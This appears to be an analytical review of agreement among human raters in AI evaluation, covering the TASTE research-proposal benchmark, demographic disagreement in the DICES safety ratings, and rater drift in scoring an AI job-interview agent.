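The results below are for proposals written for the same question. They exclude ties.

| Rater's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion alone did not raise agreement. Across all judgments, agreement went from 53% to 49%, a change small enough to be noise. Without discussion, keeping only the confident judgments raised agreement from 53% to 59%. Agreement was clearly above chance only for judgments that raters held with strong confidence after discussion, which made up 58 of the 285 comparisons (20%). Agreement on the rest was about 44%.

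Discussion could have raised agreement among strong-confidence judgments in two ways. A rater who discovers a misreading may correct the score, which improves the judgment. A rater who hears a good counterargument may keep the score but report less confidence, which removes a doubtful judgment from the strong-confidence group without improving it. Baig and colleagues tested whether averaging two partners' first scores would work as well as having them talk. Averaging gave 57% agreement, so they conclude that discussion adds information that the individual scores lack. However, the averaged scores kept the confidence labels from before the discussion, so the test cannot show whether discussion improved the scores or the confidence labels.

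The rise from 59% to 68% is also barely larger than its standard error, even if every comparison counts as independent. Better evidence that discussion helps comes from strong-confidence judgments in which the rater scored two proposals at least two points apart. The other pair agreed with 46% of these before discussion (26 comparisons) and 83% afterwards (18 comparisons). A misreading can easily produce a confident, extreme score, and a partner who has read the same page is well placed to catch the mistake. With so few comparisons, though, the size of the effect is very uncertain.

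Seven researchers reported strong confidence in some of their judgments after discussion. Each of them agreed with the other pair more often on those confident judgments than on their solo judgments overall. For six of them, the rate on the confident judgments is based on eight or fewer comparisons each. The seventh, R1, supplied 30 of the 58 comparisons, and R1's agreement rate was only two points higher on them, at 62%.

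### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had a language model, Claude Fable 5, sort 129 disagreements by their main cause, so the share attributed to each cause is approximate.

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights for importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% |
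| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Misreadings, confusing text and gaps in knowledge account for about a third of the disagreements. More time, clearer writing or a better-matched rater could prevent many of these disagreements. Six minutes is a short time to judge a research plan, and the raters sometimes scored proposals outside their specialism. Baig and colleagues recommend giving future raters work from their narrower areas of expertise.

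Nearly a quarter of the disagreements were about facts that nobody yet knew. If two researchers disagree about whether a technique will generalise, one of them may be right, but someone would have to run the experiment to find out, because rereading or discussing the proposal won't settle the question.

The 21% of disagreements that arose from different weights may have no correct answer. In one discussion, R1's top choice was a proposal to check whether jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training, leave detectable traces in the model's behaviour. R1 thought it was the simplest first step. R2 found it unoriginal and preferred a proposal that drew on earlier findings about jailbroken models. After they talked, R1 gave the two proposals the same score but kept the first nominally ahead, and R2 still preferred the other. Both raters understood the proposals and knew why they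 disagreed.

### From 135 proposals to 92 pairs

To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues took every pair of proposals that the same researcher had scored with strong confidence after discussion. The two proposals could answer different questions. They kept only the pairs whose scores differed by at least two points and used the researcher's preference as the gold label. This produced 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them and another in 36, so they limited each proposal to ten appearances. That left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

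These labels were hard to check because 74 of the 92 pairs combine proposals from different questions, and often no researcher outside the discussion had scored both. Baig and colleagues instead drew one score for each proposal from the researchers in the other discussion pair. For example, if R1 preferred a monitoring proposal that R4 scored 4 to a jailbreak proposal that R6 scored 2, those scores would support R1's label, even though neither R4 nor R6 compared the two. This method produced a preference for 85 pairs and matched the label on 77% of them.

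The estimate is probably a little low for the pairs it covers, because differences in severity between raters such as R4 and R6 add noise. When Baig and colleagues counted only researchers who had scored both proposals in a pair, agreement was 83%, but they could do this for only 50 of the 92 pairs.

The estimate also depends on other choices. Baig and colleagues limited each proposal to ten appearances, so they had to choose which pairs to drop. Repeated random choices gave agreement between 70% and 82%. Four proposals still appear ten times each, and removing them leaves 52 pairs and lowers human agreement to about 70%.

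### What the filters leave out

A judgment could enter the benchmark only if the rater was sure and saw a large difference. Among proposals written for the same question, 18 of the 285 comparisons made after discussion (6%) met both conditions, and agreement on those 18 was 83%.

The two-point gap rules out many pairs, because 72% of the researchers' scores were a 2 or a 3. Two proposals with those scores can't be two points apart, so every pair must include at least one proposal that scored 1, 4 or 5. Baig and colleagues count only 14 such proposals among the benchmark's 50. TASTE therefore mostly tests whether a judge can recognise about 14 proposals that one researcher found unusually good or bad.

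There is a good argument for filtering in this way. Without it, the benchmark's labels would have been little better than chance. The filters use one researcher's confidence and scores, regardless of whether anyone else agreed. If the confident judgments had been personal quirks, researchers outside the discussion would have matched them about half the time. They matched them far more often, so the labels must reflect something that other researchers could also see.

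The researchers' agreement was close to chance on ordinary pairs of proposals from the same question. Research managers usually face a similar choice, between several reasonable plans for the same problem. TASTE's 18 pairs from the same question all have a wide gap in the labeller's scores, so the 77% does not show that experts can dependably tell which of two similar projects is better.

The confidence filter also affected whose judgments entered the benchmark. R1 supplied 38 of the 92 labels and R3 supplied 27, together 71% of the total, while four of the ten researchers supplied none. Reporting strong confidence and using the ends of the scale may be partly habits, like severity, and do not necessarily indicate better judgment. Researchers in the other discussion pair supported the label by majority on 63 of the 92 pairs, contradicted it on 16, split evenly on six, and gave no usable preference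 on seven.

Baig and colleagues collected ratings for 24 more questions but left them out of the benchmark because agreement was much lower, which they took as a sign of lower quality. They may be right, as only four of the ten researchers took part and the proposals came from a slightly different process. But if evaluators exclude ratings because agreement is low, the agreement they report will be higher than a new group of raters would produce.

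Noise in unfiltered ratings can be mistaken for a finding. In a separate exercise, Baig and colleagues had researchers compare AI-written proposals with paraphrased human ones, without a discussion stage or confidence ratings. Each side won about half the time. Agreement between the raters was also about 50%, and raters who choose at random will make any two sources look equal, so the result doesn't establish that AI proposals had reached human quality. A comparison between Opus 4.6's proposals with and without the elaborate generation process also came out at about 50%. Baig and colleagues sensibly attribute both results mostly to noise.

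### AI models' scores as evidence about the labels

The 19 AI models that Baig and colleagues tested on TASTE in August 2026 did poorly, averaging about 52%. Scores ranged from 41% to 60%, and Claude Fable 5 scored highest. In November, Sarah Wang reran the benchmark with newer models, and her paper *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* reports that two other new models scored near chance. These are among the strongest models available, so their low scores need explaining.

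Luck may be part of the explanation. A model that guesses on 92 pairs will usually score between 40% and 60%, and with more than 20 models tested, a few should fall below 50% even if none is biased against the labels.

Another possibility is that the models apply a different standard from the researchers. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, more feasible and more novel. The models' own preferences correlated at 0.56 to 0.83 with their importance ratings and hardly at all with their novelty ratings. The researchers' labels showed the reverse pattern, correlating at 0.36 to 0.51 with the models' novelty ratings and at most 0.23 with their importance ratings. The models and the researchers may have identified much the same features in the proposals but weighed them differently, as the researchers did among themselves.

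The scoring scale may have encouraged this emphasis on novelty. Its lowest mark was for a typical idea from a language model, so a rater who followed the instructions would penalise proposals for resembling what a language model writes. This is reasonable if the aim is to find ideas that models do not already produce in quantity, but it is less clearly a measure of which project would make AI safer. Researchers can test whether novelty deserves so much weight by carrying out the proposed projects.

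When both proposals in a pair came from the same question, the models also tended to favour the one that answered it more directly. The researchers had set directness aside, and the models had seen the same rubric as the researchers. Fable 5 matched 69% of the labels on pairs from different questions but only 31% on pairs from the same question. Hiding the question raised five models' accuracy on the same-question pairs by 17 points on average. A score below chance can therefore come from a consistent preference for the wrong quality rather than a lack of judgment. Accuracy also depended on how the task was worded. Claude Opus 5 scored 51% when told to predict a particular researcher's scores and 62% when asked for its own opinion.

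The results give little support to the idea that models look bad only because of a few bad labels. If mistaken labels were the main problem, models should do much better on pairs where the other researchers supported the label than on pairs where they contradicted it. Fable 5 scored 64% on supported pairs and 56% on contradicted ones, while Kimi K3, which came second overall, scored 57% and 56%. This is weak evidence because there are only 16 contradicted pairs, and it cannot rule out an error that most of the researchers share.

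Models do much better on a test of research taste that does not depend on anyone's opinion. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate coding agent ran the experiments for every model. The paper measured how much compute each model needed to match a human expert's score. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much compute as the best human attempt, a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

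The two results are compatible. Sherburn fixed the research problem in advance and tested how well a model worked on it, whereas the TASTE researchers also judged whether a problem was worth working on. A model could be excellent at designing experiments and poor at choosing problems. But the contrast between the results makes it harder to read a low TASTE score as a general lack of research judgment. *TasteVal* checks judgments against an outcome, so it can detect when a model does better than the experts. On TASTE, a model that judged better than the researchers would lose points wherever it disagreed with them.

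### Small panels in health care

TASTE had four raters per proposal, a planned discussion and a separate pair of researchers to check each judgment. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 health-care studies, published between 2023 and July 2025, in which people assessed language models' answers. Panels generally had five members or fewer, and most often consisted of clinicians from a single specialty. Some of the 45 studies on public health used panels that mixed different kinds of evaluator, but none of the 26 on clinical care did.

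Yang and colleagues use "reliability" to mean whether a model's answers can be trusted, not whether raters agree. Their findings still matter for agreement, because clinicians from one specialty are likely to share some errors, and adding more clinicians from that specialty would not remove them.

The studies also used different scales and criteria. Five-point scales were common, as were the researchers' own rubrics. Yang and colleagues sorted the varied criteria into six groups: accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity, safety and consistency. Criteria with the same name could still mean different things. For instance, one study counted both agreement with clinical guidelines and being up to date as parts of accuracy. Five of the 71 studies did not define their criteria. An average accuracy of 4.2 in one study and 3.8 in another may therefore reflect how each panel understood accuracy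 and how strict its few members were. The studies often listed evaluator subjectivity and the lack of standard criteria among their limitations.

### Tasks on which experts agree more

Professionals seem to agree more about finished work than about plans. In *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias, Proehl and colleagues at OpenAI had experienced people from 44 occupations compare AI and human versions of work such as legal briefs and engineering designs, without knowing which was which. The graders agreed 71% of the time, compared with 53% for the safety researchers before any filtering. TASTE's finished pairs reached 77%, but that figure includes only judgments that graders felt sure about, so the 53% is the fairer comparison.

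Two differences between the tasks probably help the *GDPval* graders. They can check a spreadsheet or a brief against the instructions, while the value of a research proposal depends on experiments that nobody has run. They also spent more than an hour on an average comparison, while the safety researchers had six minutes for each proposal. Because the studies differ in both respects, comparing them cannot separate the two effects. Conceptual arguments are likely also hard to rate, because there may never be an experiment that settles them. Baig and colleagues consider the dataset of rated conceptual arguments by Cooper, Oesterheld, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) the closest work to their own because its experts also rate material for which no ground truth is available.

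Narrower questions should also make agreement easier. For *HealthBench* (2025), Arora, Wei, Hicks and colleagues at OpenAI had 262 physicians write specific criteria, each worth a number of points, for judging replies to health questions. One criterion might be that the reply tells the user to call an ambulance. Two doctors can agree on that more consistently than on how good the whole reply is. But someone still has to choose the criteria and decide how much weight each gets. In TASTE, different weights caused a fifth of the disagreements. In *HealthBench*, the physicians who write the criteria set the weights in advance, so checking whether replies meet the criteria cannot show whether other physicians would have weighted them differently.

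Experts agree most when the work plainly fails. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects, such as animations and architectural drawings, and asked human evaluators whether a reasonable client would accept the result in place of a professional's. The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but when the index appeared, the best agent succeeded on only 2.5% of projects. Two evaluators who each accepted 3% of the work at random would agree on 94.2% of it. The evaluators were surely not guessing, since many of the failures were obvious, with missing or corrupted files. But a figure so close to chance agreement is weak evidence of how consistently they would judge work that was nearly good enough. Agents have improved much since then, and their evaluators now face many more such cases.

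## Safety ratings by large and varied groups of raters

Most annotation projects collect three to five ratings per item, which is too few to show how divided people are. Suppose half of a population considers a chatbot's reply safe and half does not. Three people picked at random will all agree a quarter of the time, and the evaluator will think the item is clear. If 90% of people consider the reply safe, three raters will disagree 27% of the time. A two-to-one vote also can't show whether the dissenter has a different view or clicked the wrong button. With a hundred ratings per item, researchers can estimate the split in the population and check whether the dissenters have anything in common.

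### The design of DICES

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) published the best-known collection of this kind, the *DICES Dataset* (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety). Its two parts contain conversations of at most five turns in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer.

| | DICES-990 | DICES-350 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 990 | 350 |
| Raters recruited | 173, in the US and India | 123, in the US |
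| Raters removed | 13 | 19 |
| Ratings per conversation | 60–70 | 104 after removals |
| Safety questions | 24 | 16 |
| Expert safety labels | None | All conversations |

Raters judged only the chatbot's last reply. They answered yes, no or unsure to questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and policy violations. A single "yes" made the rater's overall verdict "unsafe". In DICES-350, just over 60% of the verdicts were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

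The single-yes rule makes these verdicts sensitive to rater mistakes. Because each conversation has 16 questions, a rater who wrongly answered "yes" to 2% of them at random would rate 28% of safe conversations unsafe. Some of the disagreement in DICES may therefore come from the single-yes rule.

The organisers removed raters who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. According to *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023), they also treated unusually frequent disagreement with other raters as a warning sign. This criterion is awkward in a study of disagreement because it can flag people with sincere but rare opinions, but the organisers inspected each flagged rater's answers by hand before excluding anyone.

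For DICES-350, one trust-and-safety expert labelled each conversation and five others verified the label. The crowd's majority contradicted this gold label on 34% of conversations. On 30% the expert said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe", and on 4% the reverse. If the experts labelled about half of the conversations unsafe, as the sampling plan intended, the crowd rated roughly three in five of those safe. Random errors can't explain this, because they mostly cancel out among 104 people. Either the crowd tended to overlook the same problems or the experts applied a different standard.

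### One conversation with 104 raters

In one conversation, a person suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully answers that it will be there when the person returns. Of the 104 raters, 35 called the reply safe, 61 called it unsafe and 8 were unsure. Homan and colleagues report that 36% of the 25 White raters called it unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters. They suggest that the history of racist violence in America made Black raters more sensitive to the reference.

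A small panel's label depends heavily on who is on the panel. If three raters were drawn at random from all 104, a majority would choose "unsafe" 63% of the time. That figure would be 29% if all three were drawn from the White raters and 79% if they were drawn from the Black raters.

The explanation is plausible, but one conversation is weak evidence for it. The gap between the two small groups is 34 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 7 to 60. Even if Black and White raters held identical views, a gap this large would occur by chance on about 2% of evenly divided conversations, and the example came from a set of 350 conversations.

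### Separating group effects from individual ones

Using all the conversations helps, but only if the analysis accounts for the same people having rated all of them. Some raters are stricter than others, so verdicts from the same person are not independent. The 23 Black raters supplied 8,050 verdicts and the 25 White raters 8,750. Suppose the two groups differ by five percentage points in how often they say "unsafe", and individual rates have a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error of the difference is then 5.8 points, and two random groups of this size could easily differ by five. An analyst who treated every verdict as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.7 points and wrongly consider the gap beyond doubt.

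A multilevel model allows for this by giving every rater and every conversation a term of its own:

tendency to say "unsafe" = overall level + rater + conversation + group effects + error

The rater term accounts for how severely each person rates, and the conversation term accounts for how alarming people in general find the content. The model then attributes an effect to a group only if its members differ from other people by more than individual variation would produce. Other terms let the effect of one characteristic depend on another, so the difference between women and men can vary by race.

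Homan and colleagues fitted such models to both parts of DICES, which had 252 raters in all. Race alone had no clear effect on the ratings, and the effect of gender alone was uncertain. Combinations of race and gender mattered more. South Asian women were less likely than White raters to call a conversation safe, while East Asian women were an estimated 54% less likely than White men to say "unsafe".

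Age had the clearest effect of any single characteristic, but its direction is uncertain. Homan and colleagues report in their results that each older generation gave fewer "safe" ratings, but in their discussion they write that younger raters were more likely to say "unsafe".

Some of the most striking results involve very few people. Indigenous raters' estimated chance of saying "unsafe" rose from 20% on benign conversations to 53% on extreme ones, while White raters' rose by only 11 percentage points, but there were only ten Indigenous raters. Those without a college education seemed about three times as likely as White raters to say "unsafe", but the interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71, which includes 1, meaning no difference.

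Because a model like this averages each group's reactions over many conversations, it can also miss differences that appear only on particular content. The estimated effect of race can be near zero even if raters of different races react very differently to the few conversations that mention lynching.

### Repeating the exercise with new raters

If a group difference is real, it should reappear with other members of the same groups. Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023), in *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, collected 40 ratings for each of the 990 conversations and did so again four months later. Each round had 96 raters, and 19 people took part in both. In the second round, raters split almost evenly on about a quarter of the conversations, with 15 to 25 votes on each side.

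Both rounds used the same conversations, questions and two recruitment pools. The paper compares the rounds only for returning raters, some of whom contradicted their earlier answers. It doesn't report whether, or how often, the majority verdict on a conversation changed.

In the second round, some groups did disagree among themselves more than others. Judging from the published distances, two American raters typically differed on about 1.1 of the 24 questions about a conversation, and two Indian raters on about 2.3. Men also disagreed among themselves more than women did, except in the United States, where the figure was about 1.1 for both sexes. The figure was highest, at 4.4, among Indian men from the smaller recruitment pool, which supplied only 12 Indian raters, men and women combined. The difference between men and women may therefore come from a few people.

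*Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) provides a better test of whether group effects recur. The study used D3CODE, a collection of online comments that more than 4,000 people from several countries had rated for toxicity, and randomly split the raters into two halves of similar make-up. Roughly half of the effects appeared in both halves. Evaluators should therefore be cautious about expecting a group effect found in one pool of raters to recur in another, even with the same comments and instructions.

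### Images and text

*Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to AI-generated images. Its 630 raters covered 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. About 32 of them rated each of 1,000 images, together with its prompt, from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful). Agreement was low. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) reports 31,980 responses and an inter-rater reliability of 0.24 for the released version of the data.

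Group differences were statistically clear but modest. A randomly chosen woman's rating had a 0.55 probability of being higher than a randomly chosen man's, where 0.50 would mean no difference. The corresponding probability was 0.57 for Black and White raters and 0.503 for the youngest and oldest generations. Groups defined by more than one trait were more distinctive. Black raters agreed with each other 1.12 times as much as with raters outside their group, and for the youngest Black raters the ratio was 1.38.

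Raters scored each image for how harmful they found it themselves and for how harmful other people might find it, and the size of the gaps depended on which question they were answering.

| Average score | Harm to self | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Black raters | 1.20 | 1.35 |
| White raters | 0.77 | 1.15 |

Groups of raters differed less when asked what might offend other people than when asked what offended them personally. The gap between women and men fell from 0.23 to 0.09, and the gap between Black and White raters fell from 0.43 to 0.20. *Just a strange pic* (2025) suggests, as a possible reason, that women and non-White raters may be more sensitive to the kinds of image that more often depict them.

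The experts and the varied raters also disagreed in the opposite direction from those in DICES. For a quarter of the images, most experts chose safe and the varied raters chose unsafe. Disagreement was noticeably higher for images involving stereotypes and bias than for sexual or violent ones. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that images are more ambiguous than text, but the way they selected the images may matter as much. They preferred images on which experts disagreed with each other or with the person who had submitted the image as harmful. Most experts had rated about three quarters of the final set safe, so the varied raters had far more chances to be stricter than the experts than to be more lenient.

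### How much demographics explain

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, found that demographics explain little of the disagreement between raters. Any single characteristic accounted for at most 1.7% of the variation between people rating the same item in DICES, and at most 6.2% across three datasets. Two raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 points more often than two from different groups.

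A group difference can be noticeable even when it explains little of the variance. If two groups of equal size are split about evenly overall on whether an item is unsafe, 1.7% of the variance corresponds to a difference of about 13 points, such as 44% against 57% calling it unsafe. Even the 34-point gap on the lynching conversation accounts for only about 11% of the variation among the Black and White raters. Race poorly predicts any one person's vote, but replacing all the raters from one group with raters from another could change the majority on close items. Wang and colleagues likewise note that averaging removes individual quirks and leaves the group difference visible.

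Other reanalyses also suggest that average demographic effects are small and unstable. Maurer and colleagues examined four datasets of harmful language. In two of them, no demographic characteristic had an effect on its own once the model accounted for differences between individual raters and items. Groups differed only in how they reacted to particular content. In one dataset, for example, hateful words raised older people's ratings more than younger people's.

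Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, conclude that ethnicity and gender consistently contribute to polarised ratings, but their figures for DICES are less consistent. On a scale from −1 to 1, the score for Black raters was −0.043 in one part of the dataset and 0.091 in the other.

Averages over the whole pool can still hide a mismatch with one group. In *AltRA-Test* (2026), four language models passed a test of whether they could stand in for DICES-350 raters in general. When the test required them to pass within each of 13 demographic groups, three of the four failed with Latinx raters.

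### Disagreement as error or as information

Researchers disagree about what to do with split votes. Some think each item has a correct label and disagreement shows that some raters missed it, so they take a majority vote, have the raters discuss the item, or drop it as too hard. Others think people with different backgrounds can reasonably judge the same reply differently, and that reducing their ratings to a single label discards evidence about who might be harmed.

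Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that whether disagreement between raters is an error depends on the task. If raters count how often a name occurs in a document, any disagreement is a mistake. If they identify sexist language, they have to draw on their own beliefs and experience, so some of the disagreement is worth keeping, though some still comes from inattention or unclear instructions.

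Some disagreements in DICES come from rater error, and others from gaps in the safety policy. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) fitted a set of simple rules to each DICES-350 rater's labels and compared it with rules fitted to the experts' labels. Some raters mistakenly marked conversations unsafe because the user had behaved badly, although the instructions were to judge only the chatbot. Clearer instructions would help with this. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of challenging a harmful remark. The experts called such replies safe, but the policy didn't specify whether they were, so more careful rating would not have resolved the disagreement.

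Oesterling and colleagues count 123 raters per conversation, so their analysis appears to include the 19 whom the organisers had rejected. This would exaggerate the share of plain mistakes. Their examples of group differences also come from individual conversations. In one, a user insists that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot kindly changes the subject to the wonders of nature. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. How firmly a chatbot should correct a factual error may be a matter of perspective.

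A difference between groups' ratings does not by itself show who is harmed. Some of the White women in the image study explained their ratings by saying that an image might offend other people, such as Argentinians shown living in poverty. Their scores are evidence of concern, but Argentinians could better judge whether the image offends them. A group may also be at risk from content its members don't recognise as dangerous, such as false medical advice.

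Forcing people to agree can make labels worse. Kraus and Kroll retell the case of UCLA researchers who classified television programmes by violence and concentrated on getting their coders to agree. They succeeded, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

### Different verdicts on the same item

The method of combining votes can decide the label. For the lynching conversation, the published votes give these results:

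| Method | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Majority of all 104 raters | Unsafe (59%) |
| Majority of the White raters | Not unsafe (36%) |
| Unsafe if most of any racial group says so | Unsafe (70% of Black raters) |
| Expert-written policy | Depends on the wording |
| Whole distribution | 35 safe, 8 unsure, 61 unsafe |

Majority vote is easy to compute and always produces a usable label, but the label doesn't show how close the vote was, and it depends on the mix of raters recruited. A group that makes up a fifth of the pool can be outvoted even when all its members agree. For most demographic groups in DICES, Oesterling and colleagues identified kinds of reply that the group considered unsafe but the overall majority did not.

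They suggest adding each group's distinctive objections to the majority's rules, so that a reply counts as unsafe if any group would flag it. This protects minorities but causes more false alarms. Suppose every rater, whatever their race, has a 35% chance of calling a certain reply unsafe. DICES-350 has five racial groups of 13 to 25 raters each, and about a third of the time, a majority of at least one group would call the reply unsafe by chance. A majority of all 104 raters would almost never do so.

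An expert-written policy gives more consistent labels and lets a developer explain each decision. In this conversation, raters would probably label the reply safe under a policy that prohibits only hateful words from the chatbot itself, since the reply is a friendly goodbye. They would label it unsafe under a policy against going along with a user's reference to racist violence. Homan and colleagues don't give the expert's label. However, the people who write a policy settle the contested question in advance, and every rater who follows it will repeat their mistakes.

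Reporting the whole distribution preserves the most information, but it takes much more of raters' time. At the median time of two minutes per conversation, the 36,400 verdicts in DICES-350 took about 1,200 hours, whereas three raters per conversation would have taken 35. Language models are not yet a dependable substitute for the extra people. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026), models used to reproduce the verdicts of different cultural groups did not consistently beat always answering "unsafe" on one of three datasets.

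A distribution of ratings also doesn't determine whether to block a reply. A developer who blocks replies that more than half of raters call unsafe would block this one, but a developer who sets the threshold at two thirds would not.

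## Ratings repeated over time, and rater drift

A developer who has people rate a chatbot every month will see the scores move. This may be because the chatbot changed, because new raters are harsher or more lenient than the old ones, or because the same raters changed their standards, which psychometricians call rater drift. A fall in the average from 4.2 to 3.9 looks the same in all three cases, but the chatbot needs fixing only in the first.

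### An AI interviewer scored for five months

In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) tried to separate these causes for Zara, an AI agent that conducts job interviews by video call. Zara belongs to micro1, a company that recruits people for AI training and other remote work and that also employed the reviewers. Between March and August 2026, the reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches, about one every two weeks. They completed a checklist for each recording, with nine groups of checks covering things such as how long Zara paused before answering and whether the video froze. The main index is the share of checks passed in each group, averaged across the nine groups and expressed in standard deviations of the scores for individual recordings.

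Reviewer A worked on every batch, and did so alone until 21 May. Reviewer B then joined and took about half of each batch. A third reviewer scored 47 recordings in one batch. Zhang and Esposito write the change in the average score between two batches as a sum:

change in batch mean = change in the agent + Σ (change in a reviewer's share of the batch × that reviewer's offset) + change in random error

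A reviewer's offset is how far their scores lie above or below reviewer A's for interviews of the same quality. In the batches they shared, B scored 0.79 standard deviations lower than A. When B's share rises from zero to half, the middle term is 0.5 × (−0.79), so the batch mean falls by about 0.4 standard deviations even if the agent has not changed.

On 9 May reviewer A scored the whole batch, and on 10 August reviewer B scored 43% of that day's batch. The average rose by only 0.13 between the two. B scored 0.79 lower than A, which lowered the August average by 0.43 × 0.79 = 0.34, and the corrected rise was 0.48. Over the whole five months, the raw scores had practically no trend (0.002 standard deviations per month), which would have suggested that the engineering work had achieved nothing, but the corrected index rose by 0.53.

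The batch a recording came from explains 1.4% of the variance in the index. Adding the reviewer raises this to 16.2%. Most of the remaining 84% is variation between interviews. Averaging over 200 recordings reduces that variation but not the reviewer's offset.

A single correction for severity would not have aligned the two raters' scores. B scored 1.40 standard deviations lower than A on pauses but only 0.13 lower on the structure of the conversation, and the two agreed on whether the video froze. They differed most on checklist items that required a judgment of degree, such as how long a pause is too long. But B was more lenient than A about the worst failures, and marked 2.0% of interviews as critical failures, compared with A's 5.0%.

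### Drift that both reviewers share

The correction assumes that the 0.79 difference between the reviewers reflects only severity. They scored different recordings from the same batches, so this holds only if neither tended to get the harder interviews. The correction also assumes that the difference was constant, but in the nine batches that both reviewers worked on, it ranged from 0.53 to 0.90, which is more variation than chance alone would usually produce. One reviewer's standards therefore probably shifted a little relative to the other's. This matters little for the overall trend, because reviewer A's scores alone, which need no correction, rose slightly faster than the corrected index.

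Drift in the same direction by both reviewers would be a more serious problem. If A and B both became more lenient, the difference between them would stay the same and the index would rise. Zhang and Esposito acknowledge that they could not distinguish this from an improvement in the agent. They assume it did not happen, since the checklist and the reviewers stayed the same.

The timing of the improvement leaves some doubt about its cause. The largest jump, of 0.34 standard deviations, came between the batches of 21 May and 1 June, seven weeks after the last logged update to the agent and just after reviewer B had joined. Reviewer A had worked alone until then and may have begun to read the checklist differently once she had a colleague, though nothing in the data shows that she did. Zhang and Esposito suggest other explanations, including an unlogged update, a change by the supplier of the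 underlying AI model, and a different mix of job applicants. The ratings are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

The reviewers also gave each interview an overall mark from 1 to 10, and these marks showed no clear improvement. The checklist can miss things that a reviewer notices. When the company tried changes on a test version of the agent, the average overall mark fell from 8.5 to 3.9 within weeks, while the index hardly changed. One person gave nearly all of these marks, so a change of reviewers cannot explain the fall.

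### How long a score stays informative

Because the agent can change without anyone noticing, an evaluation goes out of date. Zhang and Esposito estimated how fast from the movement in the corrected index between logged updates. In a typical week this movement had a standard deviation of 0.086. If it accumulates at random, the uncertainty about the agent h weeks after the last batch is

√(variance at the last batch + 0.086² × h)

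This comes to 0.18 standard deviations after four weeks and reaches 0.20 after about five. The largest change in the index around any logged update was also 0.20, so after five weeks without new ratings, the company could no longer tell whether a change that large had occurred.

The five-week figure is very imprecise, since the 95% interval for the rate of movement corresponds to anything from 1 to 21 weeks. It also depends heavily on the jump in late May. When Zhang and Esposito allowed for that jump separately, the estimated movement between updates fell to zero. If the jump came from the reviewers, the figure describes how long their standards stayed the same and provides little evidence about the agent.

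The same model gives a rule for how often to evaluate. When sampling error is small, the best interval between batches is √(2c / κq), where c is the cost of a batch, κ is the cost of acting on an inaccurate estimate, and q is the variance of the change over a week. An agent with four times the weekly variance should be evaluated twice as often. Zhang and Esposito did not know the company's costs, so they do not recommend an interval.

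### Support tickets as an outside check

Complaints from job applicants do not pass through the reviewers, so they provide some check on drift that the reviewers share. The company has daily counts of support tickets by category from 5 May. Between then and 17 September, tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical problems. The number of interview tickets stayed roughly level, but the number of interviews about doubled. Tickets per interview fell by 7% a month.

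This makes it less likely that the whole improvement came from more lenient rating, but the support is weak. The counts don't cover the first six weeks of ratings, and part of the decline came after the ratings ended. Up to 31 August, the falls were 8% and 4% a month, and neither is clearly different from zero. Complaints also depend on who is willing to complain, and by the summer the company was finding its applicants in different ways. Zhang and Esposito treat the tickets as evidence of the direction of the change and make no claim about its size.

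### The same rater, twice

Test-retest reliability measures how consistently one person rates the same item on separate occasions, which comparing different reviewers cannot show. Researchers seldom collect it. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) cites a count by Abercrombie and colleagues (2025), who found that 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing, report it. That share, 0.07%, exaggerates the neglect because many of the other papers had no human labels to repeat. But *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) points out that benchmarks that do rely on human ratings also seldom report it.

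Harvey and colleagues also interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams. Very few had ever measured test-retest reliability, and some seemed not to have heard of it. One asked, "Like, check over your own work? I don't know that that's ever been done." Most had tried to reach high agreement between raters, partly because they felt others would not accept their labels without it. Two saw repeated ratings as useful separately from agreement between raters. One of them said that a rater's understanding of the concept changes during the work, which makes repeats especially important for subjective tasks. Ten researchers, all in North America, are too limited a sample to show how common these habits are, but their accounts are consistent with the count of published papers.

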